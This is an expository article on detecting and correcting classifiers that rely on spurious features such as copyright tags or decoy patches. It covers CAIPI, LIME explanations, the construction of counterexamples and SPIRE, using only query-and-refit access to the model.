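# Correcting a classifier's reliance on flagged features without gradient access

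## The problem: right answers from the wrong feature

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as images, table rows or pieces of text, into classes. Most classifiers learn their rule from labelled examples, which doesn't guarantee that the rule uses the features the labellers had in mind. A model can reach the right answer through a feature that merely happens to accompany it. Researchers call this shortcut learning, or Clever Hans behaviour, after a horse that became famous around 1900 for seeming to do arithmetic but was actually reading its questioners' faces. Many tools for correcting such a model use its gradients, the derivatives of its output or training loss. Some models have no useful gradients, and others belong to companies that do not share them. In those cases, the training data can still be changed and the model retrained.

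### A horse classifier that used a copyright tag

*Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) compared two models on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs on which models have to recognise twenty kinds of object. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises small patches of an image statistically and feeds this summary into a linear model. The other was a deep neural network. The two were nearly level on the class "horse", with an average precision of 80.45% for the Fisher vector classifier and 81.60% for the network. Average precision measures how well a model ranks the images that contain the object above those that do not.

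Bach and colleagues then computed heatmaps, which divide a model's score for an image among the image's pixels. Most of the network's score came from the horse, but almost all of the Fisher vector classifier's score came from the bottom-left corner, which held a copyright tag. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) explains that the benchmark's images came from an automatic crawl of Flickr and that the horse pictures very often carried a copyright watermark.

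*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) reports that about one fifth of the horse images had the tag, and describes tests of the dependence using edited photographs. The Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised a horse after the tag was removed from its picture, and it classified a sports car in a green meadow as a horse after the tag was pasted in. Removing the tag barely changed the network's decision. These tests edited single pictures, but the heatmap averaged over the whole class has the same bright corner, so the Fisher vector classifier's reliance on the tag was not limited to the pictures chosen.

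Neural networks can pick up the same tag, so the older design is not the only explanation. Lapuschkin and colleagues attribute their network's better behaviour partly to its earlier training on ImageNet, a far larger and more varied collection that already contained zebras and sorrel horses. Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, found that a network trained to classify five of the benchmark's classes had picked up the tag. *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) describes the same problem in a detector that had to separate horse pictures from ImageNet pictures. It also points out that a feature can separate the training data very well and still be unwanted in use, and that nothing in the training data shows that it is unwanted.

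### Why test accuracy does not show the fault

The usual way to check a classifier is to split the available data at random, train on one part and test on the other, so both parts come from the same source. If a fifth of the training horses carry a tag, so do roughly a fifth of the test horses, and a rule that uses the tag is marked correct on them.

A short inequality makes this precise. Let f and g be two decision rules, and let P be the distribution that supplies both training and test inputs. Their accuracies can differ only on inputs where the rules give different answers, so

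|accuracy(f) − accuracy(g)| ≤ P(f(x) ≠ g(x)).

If the two rules never disagree on inputs from this source, the right-hand side is zero, and no test set from the source, however large, will distinguish them.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example of this problem. The researchers trained a network to tell stars from moons in pictures. In the training set, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three features could solve the task: shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but when the researchers broke the link between object and position, it did no better than guessing. It had learned to use position, which only pictures with a different arrangement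 could reveal.

The same thing happens with real data. Geirhos and colleagues cite a model that detected pneumonia on X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. The model had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token that appears on the scan. Because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than others, the model could predict it reasonably well while learning little about the disease.

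Bach and colleagues conclude that test error is a poor measure of the model's quality on "horse". Accuracy can still be informative for other classes. On "sheep", the Fisher vector classifier trailed the network by almost 25 points, and the gap reflected a real difference in what the models used. The network used the animal's outline, while the Fisher vector classifier used mostly the texture of wool.

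### Why correct labels do not repair it

Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* that a label corrects a model only where its prediction is wrong, so the obvious remedy of collecting more labels can fail. When the classifier labels a tagged horse "horse", the annotator confirms the answer, which strengthens the tag rule as much as any other. In *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, Teso and Kersting (2018) identify a right prediction made for the wrong reason as the case that ordinary labelling misses.

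When a feature always agrees with the label, more data from the same source will not teach a model to ignore it. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) demonstrates this with a two-class dataset of colour images, each five pixels by five. In every class 1 image, the four corner pixels share one colour and the three middle pixels of the top row all differ in colour. In class 2, neither condition holds. A model can therefore classify every image correctly using either the corner rule or the top-row rule. The network in the paper learned the corner rule in every training run, regardless of its random starting point.

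The labels alone don't explain which feature a classifier learns to use. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) separates two properties that affect this: how reliably a feature indicates the label, and how easily a model can extract it from the input. A model can use an easily extracted feature over a more reliable one. For example, a printed tag in a fixed corner is easier to extract than the shape of a horse in any pose.

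In practice, the two rules often don't agree on every example. Most PASCAL VOC horses have no tag, and a dataset of cows on grass will include a few cows on beaches. The labels on these exceptions carry information about which rule is right, but that may not be enough. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) notes that very large models may memorise the exceptions and keep the shortcut for everything else.

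### Spurious features, flagged features and counterexamples

The tag is a *spurious feature*, meaning that it correlates with the label in the training data but does not determine it. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* defines spurious correlations formally. A task maps input features to a target, and some of those features are relevant to solving the task in the intended way. A correlation between the target and any other input feature is spurious, even if the correlation is exactly one.

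Some spurious correlations, like the tag, come from how people collected the data. Others exist in the world. Boats mostly float on water, and the Fisher vector classifier recognised boats largely by the water beneath them; it labelled a shipwreck on land "aeroplane". Whether a correlation counts as spurious also depends on the classifier's purpose, so a person has to decide that and can't rely on the data alone. For example, the background of a bird photograph is spurious for sorting birds by anatomy but relevant for sorting them by habitat.

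A *flagged feature* is a part of the input (pixels, words, a column) that a person, or a rule that a person wrote, has marked as one the classifier should not use. The flag does not always match the wrong feature exactly. It can miss half of the tag, or cover a hoof. Sometimes it is unclear whether a feature should be flagged at all. Ross and colleagues describe a model for prioritising pneumonia patients that had learned to treat asthma as a sign of lower risk, because the asthmatic patients in its data had received better care. The asthma column was misleading in that data, but asthma is medically relevant, and a doctor would probably not want the model to ignore it.

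Many papers call a spurious feature a "confounder", but in causal inference the word means a common cause of two variables. The 2024 survey recommends reserving the word for that meaning.

A *counterfactual* is an input that someone has edited until the model's prediction changes. The sports car with the pasted tag is one, because the tag changed the prediction from "car" to "horse". A *counterexample* is a copy of a training input with the flagged feature changed and the correct label kept, for use as additional training data. If the car photograph comes from the training set, the tagged copy becomes a counterexample once it is added to that set with the label "car". A horse picture with the tag painted out and the label "horse" is another. The edit must leave the true label unchanged. If someone edits a handwritten 3 until a model reads it as an 8, the result may really be an 8, and adding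 it with the label "3" would then teach the model an error.

### Input gradients and masks

The *input gradient* is the derivative of the model's output with respect to an input feature. For a grey-scale image, it has one number per pixel, which measures how much the output would change if that pixel became slightly lighter or darker. Training normally uses a different gradient, that of the loss with respect to the model's parameters. Ross and colleagues work with input gradients because they are perpendicular to the model's decision boundary, so constraining them constrains the boundary.

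Input gradients make sense only for differentiable models with continuous inputs, as Teso, Stammer and colleagues (2022) observe in *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning*. A word in a document, for example, can't be changed by a small amount the way a pixel's brightness can. Even for an image, the gradient describes the effect of a very small change in brightness, not the effect of removing the tag.

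A *mask* records the flags. Ross and colleagues write it as a table A with N rows, one for each training input, and D columns, one for each feature. The entry A(n, d) is 1 if feature d should not matter for input n, and 0 otherwise. A row of zeros means that nobody has flagged anything in that input.

Two of Ross and colleagues' datasets show how different masks can be. For Iris-Cancer, they joined flower measurements to tumour measurements in a table of 100 rows and 34 columns, four of them about flowers. Those four columns are the flagged feature in every row, so one decision about what to flag covers the whole dataset. The owner of such a table can even delete the columns before training, with no special method. Ross and colleagues prefer to discourage the use of flagged features rather than remove them, because human flags may be imprecise.

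MNIST is a standard collection of 28×28-pixel images of handwritten digits. To make Decoy MNIST, Ross and colleagues added a 4×4-pixel grey patch to a random corner of each image. In training, the shade of the patch is 255 − 25y, where y is the digit, so a 0 comes with a patch of shade 255 and a 9 with one of shade 30. At test time the shade is random. Datasets like this, in which an artificial patch gives away the label only in training, are called decoy datasets. The patch is the flagged feature, so each row of the mask now has sixteen ones, in positions that depend on which corner has the patch.

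The horse tag is one of the patches that move from image to image. It sits at the bottom or bottom left of the picture, in both portrait and landscape formats. The same pixels in another photograph may show grass or a leg, so we can't drop a fixed set of pixels from every image. Somebody has to mark the tag in each picture or write a rule that finds it, and this work grows with the number of images.

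### Three levels of access

Which corrections are possible depends on what the person making them can do with the model.

The most limited form of access is *query-and-refit access*, which only allows reading the model's predictions and retraining it on chosen data. This is enough for any correction made by changing the training set, such as adding counterexamples. CAIPI, Teso and Kersting's procedure for turning a user's corrections into counterexamples, needs only this access.

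An owner who can define a custom loss but can't get its derivatives has somewhat more freedom. The owner can decide how to score a candidate model, but has to improve the score by trying different settings and comparing the results. The score can include a penalty, computed from predictions alone, for how much the model's output changes when the flagged feature of an input is altered. This approach takes many runs because each trial measures how good one setting is without showing which direction to move.

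*Gradient access* means being able to differentiate the model's output or loss and to add terms to its training loss. It allows penalties on input gradients at the flagged features, such as the one in Ross and colleagues' "Right for the Right Reasons" (RRR) method. All the other corrections remain available.

| Model | What limits the access | Corrections it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | Its output moves in steps, so input gradients are zero or undefined | Changes to the data |
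| Model trained through a vendor's service | The vendor keeps the weights and the loss | Changes to the data |
| Pipeline with a non-differentiable step, tuned by its owner | Derivatives stop at that step | Changes to the data; penalties computed from predictions |
| Open neural network | Nothing | Changes to the data; penalties computed from predictions; penalties on input gradients |

A gradient can exist and still be useless, as in a random forest. A forest combines many decision trees, each of which compares columns with thresholds. Its output is flat between thresholds, so the input gradient is zero almost everywhere, even for a flagged column on which every prediction depends. A penalty on that gradient would therefore also be zero almost everywhere.

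The horse classifier is a pipeline in which only the final linear model learns from the labels. The first step turns patches of the image into histograms of local edge directions, and later steps compress these and summarise them statistically. Lapuschkin and colleagues remark that such histograms obscure the relation between single pixels and the score, so to draw a heatmap they had to spread each patch's contribution evenly over its pixels. Penalising the tag's pixels would be hard in such a system, whereas painting out the tag and retraining takes an image editor and the original training script.

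Friedrich and colleagues distinguish the same two ways of feeding a correction back into a model. Some methods change the loss to penalize reliance on a flagged feature during training. Others keep the loss unchanged and add counterexamples in which the flagged feature no longer goes with the label.

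## Flagging a feature when the model can only be queried

When a model can only be queried and refit, the only evidence about which features it uses is how its predictions respond to changes in the input. An explainer collects this evidence for one prediction at a time, and a person then decides whether the model should be using the features the explainer identifies. CAIPI repeats these two steps, usually with LIME as the explainer.

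### The CAIPI loop

CAIPI extends active learning, in which a program saves labelling effort by picking the inputs that a person should label next. In the version that Teso and Kersting published in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning* (2019), the procedure starts with a small labelled set L, a larger pool U of unlabelled inputs and a budget of T rounds. It then runs as follows:

1. Fit a model f to L.
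2. Select an input x from U.
3. Predict its label, ŷ = f(x).
4. Explain the prediction by scoring the components of x, such as its words or image patches.
5. Show the person x, ŷ and the explanation, and obtain the correct label y and, if needed, a correction C. This is the set of components that the model uses and the person considers irrelevant.
6. Make counterexamples. For each component in C, make c copies of x in which that component has a different value, and give them the label ŷ.
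7. Add x and the copies to L, remove x from U, and refit the model.

Steps 2 to 7 repeat until the budget runs out or the model is good enough.

The person's response in step 5 depends on the prediction and the explanation. If the model is right for the right reasons, the person corrects nothing, and x joins L with its label. If the prediction is wrong, the person supplies the correct label, as in ordinary active learning. Teso and Kersting assume that the explanation is then wrong too, but they don't ask the person to correct it. If the model is right for the wrong reasons, the person returns C. Only this last case produces counterexamples, so step 6 can safely reuse the predicted label, which the person has just confirmed.

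CAIPI does not use the explanation when the model's prediction is wrong. If a model labels a sports car "horse" because of a pasted copyright tag, the explanation may well point to the tag, but CAIPI uses only the corrected label, "car". Schramowski and colleagues mention using such explanations as future work.

The loop also depends on people noticing when the model gives a correct answer for the wrong reason. Teso and Kersting tested this with 17 students, who knew the true rule and watched a simulated model learn to classify three-by-three-pixel images. When the students saw only predictions, which became correct after three rounds, 35% believed that the model had learned the rule. When the same predictions came with explanations that kept highlighting the wrong pixels, 12% did. The study was small and the rule very simple, so it shows only that people can notice the mismatch under easy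 conditions.

### How LIME scores the parts of an input

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a method for explaining any classifier using only its predictions. LIME approximates the model near one input with a much simpler model whose weights a person can read.

LIME first divides the input into components it can switch on or off. In a text, the components are words, and switching one off deletes it. In an image, they are superpixels (connected patches of similar pixels), and switching one off paints it grey. LIME then creates perturbed copies by keeping a random number of randomly chosen components, and records the model's prediction for each copy.

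Copies that resemble the original count for more. If D(x, z) is the distance between the original x and a copy z, the copy's weight is

π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²),

where σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. Finally, LIME fits a linear model to the predictions. Writing z′ for the list of ones and zeros that records which components are on in z, it looks for weights w and a constant b that minimise

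Σ π(z) · (f(z) − w·z′ − b)²,

with at most K of the weights different from zero. A positive weight means that the component pushes the prediction towards the class in question, and a negative weight means that it pushes the prediction away.

Deleting one word at a time is simpler than using LIME but can miss words that matter. If either of two words is enough for a prediction, deleting only one changes nothing. Ribeiro and colleagues compared LIME with a method that removes features one after another, using classifiers that relied on at most ten known words. The simpler method did much worse on decision trees, while LIME recovered over 90% of the important words on average. The conditions were favourable because the classifiers were simple enough to read without LIME.

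### A five-word document

Suppose a classifier sorts newsgroup messages into "atheism" and "Christianity", and we use LIME to explain its prediction for the message "Posting: scripture offers no proof". The table lists some perturbed copies of the message, with invented probabilities. The proximity weights use σ = 0.5 and cosine distance, which Ribeiro and colleagues also use for text.

| Words kept | Probability of "atheism" | Proximity weight |
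|---|---|---|
| posting, scripture, offers, no, proof | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| scripture, offers, no, proof | 0.35 | 0.96 |
| posting, scripture, offers, no | 0.65 | 0.96 |
| posting, offers, no, proof | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| posting, offers | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| offers, no | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| scripture | 0.15 | 0.29 |

With K = 3, the linear fit gives "posting" a weight of +0.50, "proof" +0.20 and "scripture" −0.10, and the constant is 0.25. These values reproduce every row exactly, so the proximity weights make no difference. In a real model, the effect of one word usually depends on the others. No linear model can then fit every copy exactly, so the proximity weights determine which copies the linear model fits best.

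The true label is "atheism", so the prediction is right. The user accepts "proof" and "scripture" as relevant to the topic but rejects "posting", which comes from the message's header. The correction is therefore C = {posting}. The word "offers" is just as irrelevant, but its weight is zero, so it doesn't belong in C.

With c = 3, CAIPI adds three copies of the message, all labelled "atheism", with only the word "posting" changed. If the word is deleted, the current model gives "atheism" a probability of 0.35 and misclassifies the copy, so training on the copy can correct the model in a way that training on the original message could not.

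The word "posting" comes from a real classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues trained on messages from these two newsgroups. It reached 94% accuracy on held-out messages, but LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. On a new collection of web pages about the two subjects, accuracy was only 57.3%. When the classifier was trained without many of these words, its accuracy fell to 88.6% on the newsgroup messages but rose to 69.0% on the web pages.

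Non-experts can flag words like these. Ribeiro and colleagues asked crowd workers without machine-learning training to mark the words that the classifier should not use. Each worker saw ten explained messages per round and took 3.6 minutes on average. After three rounds, a classifier had lost about 200 words, 174 of them chosen by at least half of the workers. The classifiers became more accurate on the web pages, which the workers had never seen. This method deleted the flagged words from the data instead of making counterexamples, but CAIPI needs the same kind of flags.

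### Unstable and conflicting explanations

LIME's perturbed copies are random, so two runs on the same prediction can give different components. Teso and Kersting ran it ten times for each prediction and kept the k components it found most often. This reduces sampling noise but not any error that all ten runs share. It is also expensive when a vendor charges for predictions. Ribeiro and colleagues use 5,000 copies per run in a timing example, and at that number ten runs need 50,000 predictions to explain one input. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examines the uncertainty in LIME's explanations and warns against overlooking it.

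Choosing k, the number of components to show, is also difficult. In their newsgroup experiment, Teso and Kersting set k for each message to the number of truly relevant words, which a real user would not know. Their annotator was a program that always flagged every wrongly highlighted word. They suggest giving counterexamples from less reliable annotators a lower weight in training. Explanations can be arbitrarily bad early in training, so in the longer preprint they recommend running some rounds before showing any to the user.

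Explainers can also disagree about the same model. *One Explanation Does Not Fit XIL* (Friedrich, Steinmann and Kersting, 2023) measured this on Decoy MNIST by calculating the percentage of the patch's pixels that each explainer marked as important. (XIL is explanatory interactive learning, the family of methods that includes CAIPI.) For the uncorrected network, three explainers that use gradients marked 23.1%, 38.7% and 41.3% of the pixels, while LIME marked 59.8%.

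LIME and input gradients still disagreed after a correction with RRR. Accuracy on the test images rose from 78.9% to 98.8%, the same as for a network trained without patches. The score based on input gradients fell to zero, but LIME's score was still 32.1%. Since the patches have random shades at test time, a network that still relied on them heavily should have lost accuracy. LIME therefore probably overstated the remaining reliance, and a user who trusted it would have kept flagging the patch.

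Explainers can also miss faults. In their 2022 typology, Friedrich and colleagues include a heatmap from Grad-CAM, a gradient-based explainer for image networks, that leaves the patch unmarked even though the network's low test accuracy shows that it uses it.

A user without gradient access has fewer explainers to compare. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) lists LIME and SHAP as explainers that rely only on a model's inputs and outputs. On images, *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) found a rank correlation of 0.90 between the scores of LIME and KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP, and 0.001 between those of two gradient-based explainers. This comparison favors LIME and KernelSHAP because they scored a few superpixels, while the gradient-based explainers scored every pixel. LIME and KernelSHAP also agreed less on tables and text than on images.

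Once someone suspects a particular feature, they can test it more directly, still using only predictions. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, define a "spurious score" for a feature associated with one class. They add the feature to inputs that lack it and that the model does not assign to that class, then measure how often the prediction changes to that class. Pasting the tag onto the sports car was a single trial of this kind. They treat a model as relying on the feature if the score is above 85%, and as normal if it is below 10%.

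### Features that an explanation does not reveal

Finding a fault that nobody suspects yet is harder. Adebayo and colleagues trained models to rely on a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background, then tested whether explanations exposed the fault. The gradient-based heatmaps they tested could show a visible feature such as the tag if the user already suspected it and looked at an image that contained it. The heatmaps were less effective for the blur and sometimes indicated reliance on a feature the model did not use. In a study with 200 participants, none of the three kinds of explanation tested helped people who had not been told about the possible fault.

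Ribeiro and colleagues had a more encouraging result with LIME. They deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students. Before seeing explanations, 12 students mentioned snow as a possible feature; afterwards, 25 did. Almost half had guessed the fault without an explanation because they had all taken a machine-learning course and the ten pictures included a husky on snow that the model had called a wolf. Adebayo and colleagues did not test LIME, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also argues that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown spurious correlations, and proposes a way to compare explainers on this task.

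Some features can't be expressed in the form the explanation uses. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that classifies sepia-toned photographs as "retro". The tone covers the whole picture, so switching superpixels on and off can't reveal it. A change in a scanner's colour profile would cause the same problem.

Size is difficult for a related reason. An attribution map scores each part of an image by how sensitive the model is to it, but doesn't show which property of that part the model uses. In the stars-and-moons example, a bright patch over the moon could mean that the model used the moon's shape, its position or its number of white pixels. A user who saw only the map might conclude that the model was using the right feature.

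LIME also misses the influence of absent features, because its perturbed copies contain only components that were present in the original. If a model treats a missing copyright tag as evidence against "horse", the explanation of an untagged picture can't include the tag, since there is no tag to switch off. This is less of a problem for tables, where a column with the value "no" is still a component.

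### Choosing which inputs to inspect

An explanation can reveal a flagged feature only if the selected input contains it. Active learning usually selects inputs on which the model is uncertain, as Teso and Kersting do in their text experiment. This helps find wrong labels, but a spurious feature tends to make predictions confident and correct on data where it accompanies the label. Active learning may therefore never select an input that contains the feature, such as a tagged photo of a horse.

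Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso (2020), in *Machine Guides, Human Supervises*, demonstrate a similar problem with confident mistakes. They use an artificial dataset of 100 red points in 25 clusters, surrounded by 941 blue points. After 140 rounds, uncertainty-based selection was still choosing points near the red clusters it had already found and had missed the others. Because the user mostly sees regions where the model does well, they overestimate it. Popordanoska and colleagues call this *narrative bias* and define it as the average loss on the selected inputs minus the model's true expected loss, so a negative value means the model looks better than it is. They measure it only for labels, but note that the argument also applies to explanations.

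One remedy is to show the person a summary of the whole model and let them choose the inputs. A program fits a short list of rules, usually between 5 and 30, to the model's predictions, so it needs no gradients. One rule from a hepatitis dataset predicts death for patients between 38.5 and 48.5 years old with an alkaline phosphatase value above 73. A doctor can reject this rule and supply an example of a patient who contradicts it. But reading the rules takes more effort than checking one prediction, and a short list may leave out an important exception.

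Ribeiro and colleagues propose SP-LIME, which explains every candidate input and then picks a small set whose explanations together cover the most important components. A word that matters in many messages is likely to appear in this set, however confident the predictions are. Explaining 1,000 messages takes five million predictions if each message needs 5,000 copies. Images are harder because the program would have to match superpixels that show the same thing in different pictures.

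Random selection takes less computation and can include pictures that the model classifies confidently. If a fifth of the horse pictures have the tag, ten random horse pictures include at least one tagged picture with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. A rarer feature needs a larger sample, and the user still has to recognise the feature as a fault.

### Flags that need no explainer

Sometimes the person already knows what the model should ignore. The makers of a decoy dataset know where they put each patch, so Friedrich and colleagues could use ready-made masks as the user's feedback in the experiments for their typology. In a table, a column's name may be enough. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number was strongly correlated with the target class, and a person can see without an explainer that an ID number should not determine a diagnosis.

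An expert's rule can flag a feature across a whole dataset. Schramowski and colleagues trained a network to detect disease in sugar beet leaves from images that record many wavelengths of light. The network reached 99% accuracy, but heatmaps showed that it recognised infected samples largely by the agar, a nutrient gel on which the leaves lay. The agar's reflectance differed between healthy and infected samples. A plant physiologist decided that the background was always a wrong reason for a prediction, and the researchers applied that rule to every image using masks that separated leaf from background.

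This works because leaf and background are easy to separate. On photographs of skin lesions, the unwanted features are more varied, and *Towards Trustable Skin Cancer Diagnosis via Rewriting Model's Decision* (2023) describes marking every image pixel by pixel as too laborious. A rule can also be incomplete. Removing the headers from the newsgroup messages takes out "Posting" and "Host", but Ribeiro and colleagues found that the classifier then used the names of people who posted often.

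Flags of this kind mark features the model should ignore, whether or not it uses them. CAIPI's set C includes only features that the model uses and should ignore, so a user who starts from a rule still has to check the model, for example with the spurious score. Explanations can then reveal features the rule missed. On a dataset of skin-lesion photographs, Friedrich and colleagues had flagged the coloured patches beside some lesions. After they corrected the network for these patches, its heatmaps highlighted the dark corners of the images, which they had not flagged.

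## How counterexamples are made, and what each way assumes

Flagging a feature identifies what has to change in a training input, but not what should replace it. Depending on the replacement, the edited copies can weaken the link between the feature and the label, leave it unchanged, or create a new one.

### How many copies, and how much to change in each

CAIPI makes c copies of an input for each of the |C| flagged components in the user's correction C, so one corrected input adds c × |C| examples to the training set. With c = 5 and three flagged superpixels, one photograph adds 15 examples.

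Changing one component per copy is a problem when several components contain the same cue. Suppose a copyright tag covers three superpixels of a horse photograph, and the model can recognise the tag from any one of them. All 15 copies are labelled "horse" and still contain two intact pieces of the tag. The model can classify every copy correctly from the tag, so training on the copies does little to reduce its reliance on it.

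Teso and Kersting apply their rule less literally than this. For a sudoku puzzle, they suggest refilling all the cells in C at once. In a test on a decoy version of Fashion MNIST, a set of 70,000 clothing pictures in ten classes, they randomised the whole patch in every copy. Adding one such copy per training image raised a neural network's test accuracy from 48% to 82%. They effectively treated the patch as a single component, which is the safer reading of the rule whenever the flagged parts belong together.

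### Three ways to fill a corner

Teso and Kersting allow three substitutions: a random value, an alternative value, or the component's value in another training example of the same class. Their image experiments use only the first two. The third can fail, for example on Decoy MNIST.

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the grey patch is always in the top-left corner and each digit has n training images. Each digit has its own shade, so every 3 has a patch of shade 180 and every 8 has one of shade 55. Before any correction, an image with shade 180 is therefore certainly a 3. We then make c copies of every training image and change the shade in each copy.

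With a random value, each copy gets one of the ten shades by chance. Shade 180 then appears on the n original 3s and on about cn copies, a tenth of which are also 3s. The probability that an image with this shade is a 3 falls to

P(3 | shade 180) = (n + cn/10) / (n + cn) = (1 + c/10) / (1 + c).

With an alternative value, no copy keeps its original shade, so the probability is 1/(1 + c). At c = 9, with one copy for each of the nine other shades, every digit appears equally often with every shade, so the patch does not help predict the label. Adding more copies overcorrects. At c = 18 the probability is about 0.05, half the chance level, so shade 180 becomes evidence against a 3.

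If the donor comes from the same class, the copy is identical to the original, because every other 3 also has shade 180. Training on these copies is the same as counting the original more often.

| New shade for the copies of a 3 | P(3 \| shade 180), c = 1 | c = 5 | c = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the ten shades, at random | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| One of the nine other shades | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
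| The shade of another 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The problem remains even when the feature and the label agree only most of the time. If 90% of the 3s have shade 180, on average so do 90% of the donors, and the shade predicts the label as well as it did before. One 3 with a rare shade can donate it to many others, which spreads the rare shades over more images. This may make it harder for a model to memorise the exceptions one by one, but they remain just as rare.

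In the real Decoy MNIST, the patch sits in a random corner. Three times in four, the donor's patch is in a different corner, so the same sixteen pixels in the donor are plain background and the copy has no patch. In these cases the rule works by deleting the patch, because this dataset happens to vary the patch's position.

Same-class donors are safer when a user flags part of the digit by mistake, because a piece of another 3 is less likely than random pixels to make the label wrong. But they are safer because they supply only values that already occur with the label, and these values cannot break the link between the flagged feature and the label.

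Drawing donors from the whole training set, whatever their class, fixes this problem. The new values still occur in real data but no longer depend on the label. With ten equally common digits, this gives the same probabilities as the random rule.

### When the fill becomes a new cue

The simplest edit is to paint over the flagged feature with one fixed colour. Suppose a user flags the patch only on 3s, and a program fills it with shade 128, which no digit has. Every image with shade 128 is now a 3, so the model can fit the enlarged training set with the rule "180 or 128 means 3". Painting out the horse tag can cause the same problem. If only the horse photographs have tags, filling the tags with grey leaves grey rectangles only on horse photographs.

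Filling the patch on every digit removes the new cue but does not fully remove the old one. In the copies, where the patch has shade 128, the model has to use the digit's shape. But no copy shows an 8 with shade 180, so nothing contradicts the rule that 180 means 3. A flexible model could use the shade where it is informative and the shape elsewhere. Random shades and donors from all classes do contradict the rule, because they pair shade 180 with other digits. For a tag on horse pictures, the equivalent is to paste it onto pictures of cars and dogs as well as removing it from the horses.

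*Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* (Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar, 2021) presents SPIRE, a procedure designed around this problem. It requires only predictions, refitting and images in which someone has outlined the objects. The main example is a model that detects tennis rackets in COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs with outlined objects. The model found 86.6% of the rackets in pictures with people and 41.2% in pictures without. When the researchers hid the people behind grey boxes in pictures with both people and rackets, the prediction changed 63% of the time. Adding those pictures to the training set to correct this would introduce a new spurious pattern, because every grey box would accompany a racket.

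SPIRE therefore edits in several directions. For example, 200 training pictures might include 90 with a racket and a person, 10 with only a racket, 10 with only a person, and 90 with neither. From the first group, SPIRE adds 40 copies with the person hidden and 40 with the racket hidden. From the last group, it adds 40 copies with a racket pasted in and 40 with a person pasted in. Each of the four groups now has 90 pictures, so the presence of a person no longer predicts a racket. Half of the pictures with grey boxes show a racket, as do half of those with pasted objects. Hiding or pasting a racket changes the label, so those copies are not counterexamples, but they spread the traces of editing evenly over both labels.

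When an object is rare, full balance can require over a hundred times as many edited pictures as originals in one group. SPIRE then balances the data only partially. It adds equal numbers of edited pictures with and without the racket, and stops once rackets are equally common in pictures with and without people.

Adding or removing an object doesn't always change a picture's label. Plumb and colleagues trained a model to distinguish runways from streets, and it relied on aeroplanes, but hiding the aeroplanes does not turn a runway into a street. SPIRE therefore hid aeroplanes in the pictures that had them, pasted them into the rest, and kept all the labels, so every copy was a counterexample. As a result, most of the grey boxes used to hide aeroplanes were in pictures of runways. Even so, average precision rose from 48.9% to 83.2% on a test distribution in which half the pictures of each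 class contained an aeroplane. On the original distribution it fell from 95.0% to 92.8%. A fill that appears mostly with one label is a risk, but it doesn't always ruin the correction. The researchers tested only on unedited photographs, so a model that had learned to rely on grey boxes would have had none to use.

Most of SPIRE's gains were much smaller. For tennis rackets, balanced average precision rose only from 79.9% to 80.5%. Across COCO, where SPIRE found 29 patterns to correct, balanced average precision rose from 46.2% to 47.3%, while performance on the original distribution fell by 0.4 points. The runway model had far more room to improve because its score had dropped by almost half when aeroplanes stopped being informative.

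### Keeping the relevant region and changing the rest

A user can also mark what a model should use, rather than what it should ignore. Slany, Ott and colleagues (2022) built their image version of CAIPI this way in *CAIPI in Practice*. The user outlines the decisive region, and a program creates new images by cutting it out, scaling and rotating it, and placing it at a random position on a black background.

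They tested the method on CT scans of the chest or abdomen, and on pictures of pullovers or T-shirts. Each run started with 100 labelled images and continued for 100 rounds, and people drew the outlines. On the CT scans, the best accuracy was 96.0% without counterexamples, 95.4% with one per correction, 94.5% with three and 96.8% with five. On the clothing pictures, the run without counterexamples did best, at 95.6%. The explanations did not come to match the human outlines more closely either.

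These results provide little evidence about whether counterexamples can remove a shortcut. The images had no planted spurious feature, and ordinary active learning already reached about 96%, so there was little to correct. Each configuration also ran only once. Slany and colleagues point to a weakness in the copies, which scatter objects around the frame, while the test images show them fairly centred.

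Slany (2025), in *Enhancing Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*, replaced the cut-and-move step with a variational autoencoder. This is a pair of neural networks: an encoder that compresses an image x into a short code z, and a decoder that turns the code back into an image. The encoder outputs a mean μ and a spread σ, and the code is z = μ + σε, where ε is random noise. Repeated draws therefore give slightly different versions of the same image. Training maximises

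E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)).

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalises the distance between the encoder's distribution of codes, q, and a fixed distribution, p, usually a standard normal. Training uses all the available images and no labels. To make a counterexample, Slany decodes a new version of the image, blacks out everything outside the region the user marked, and keeps the label.

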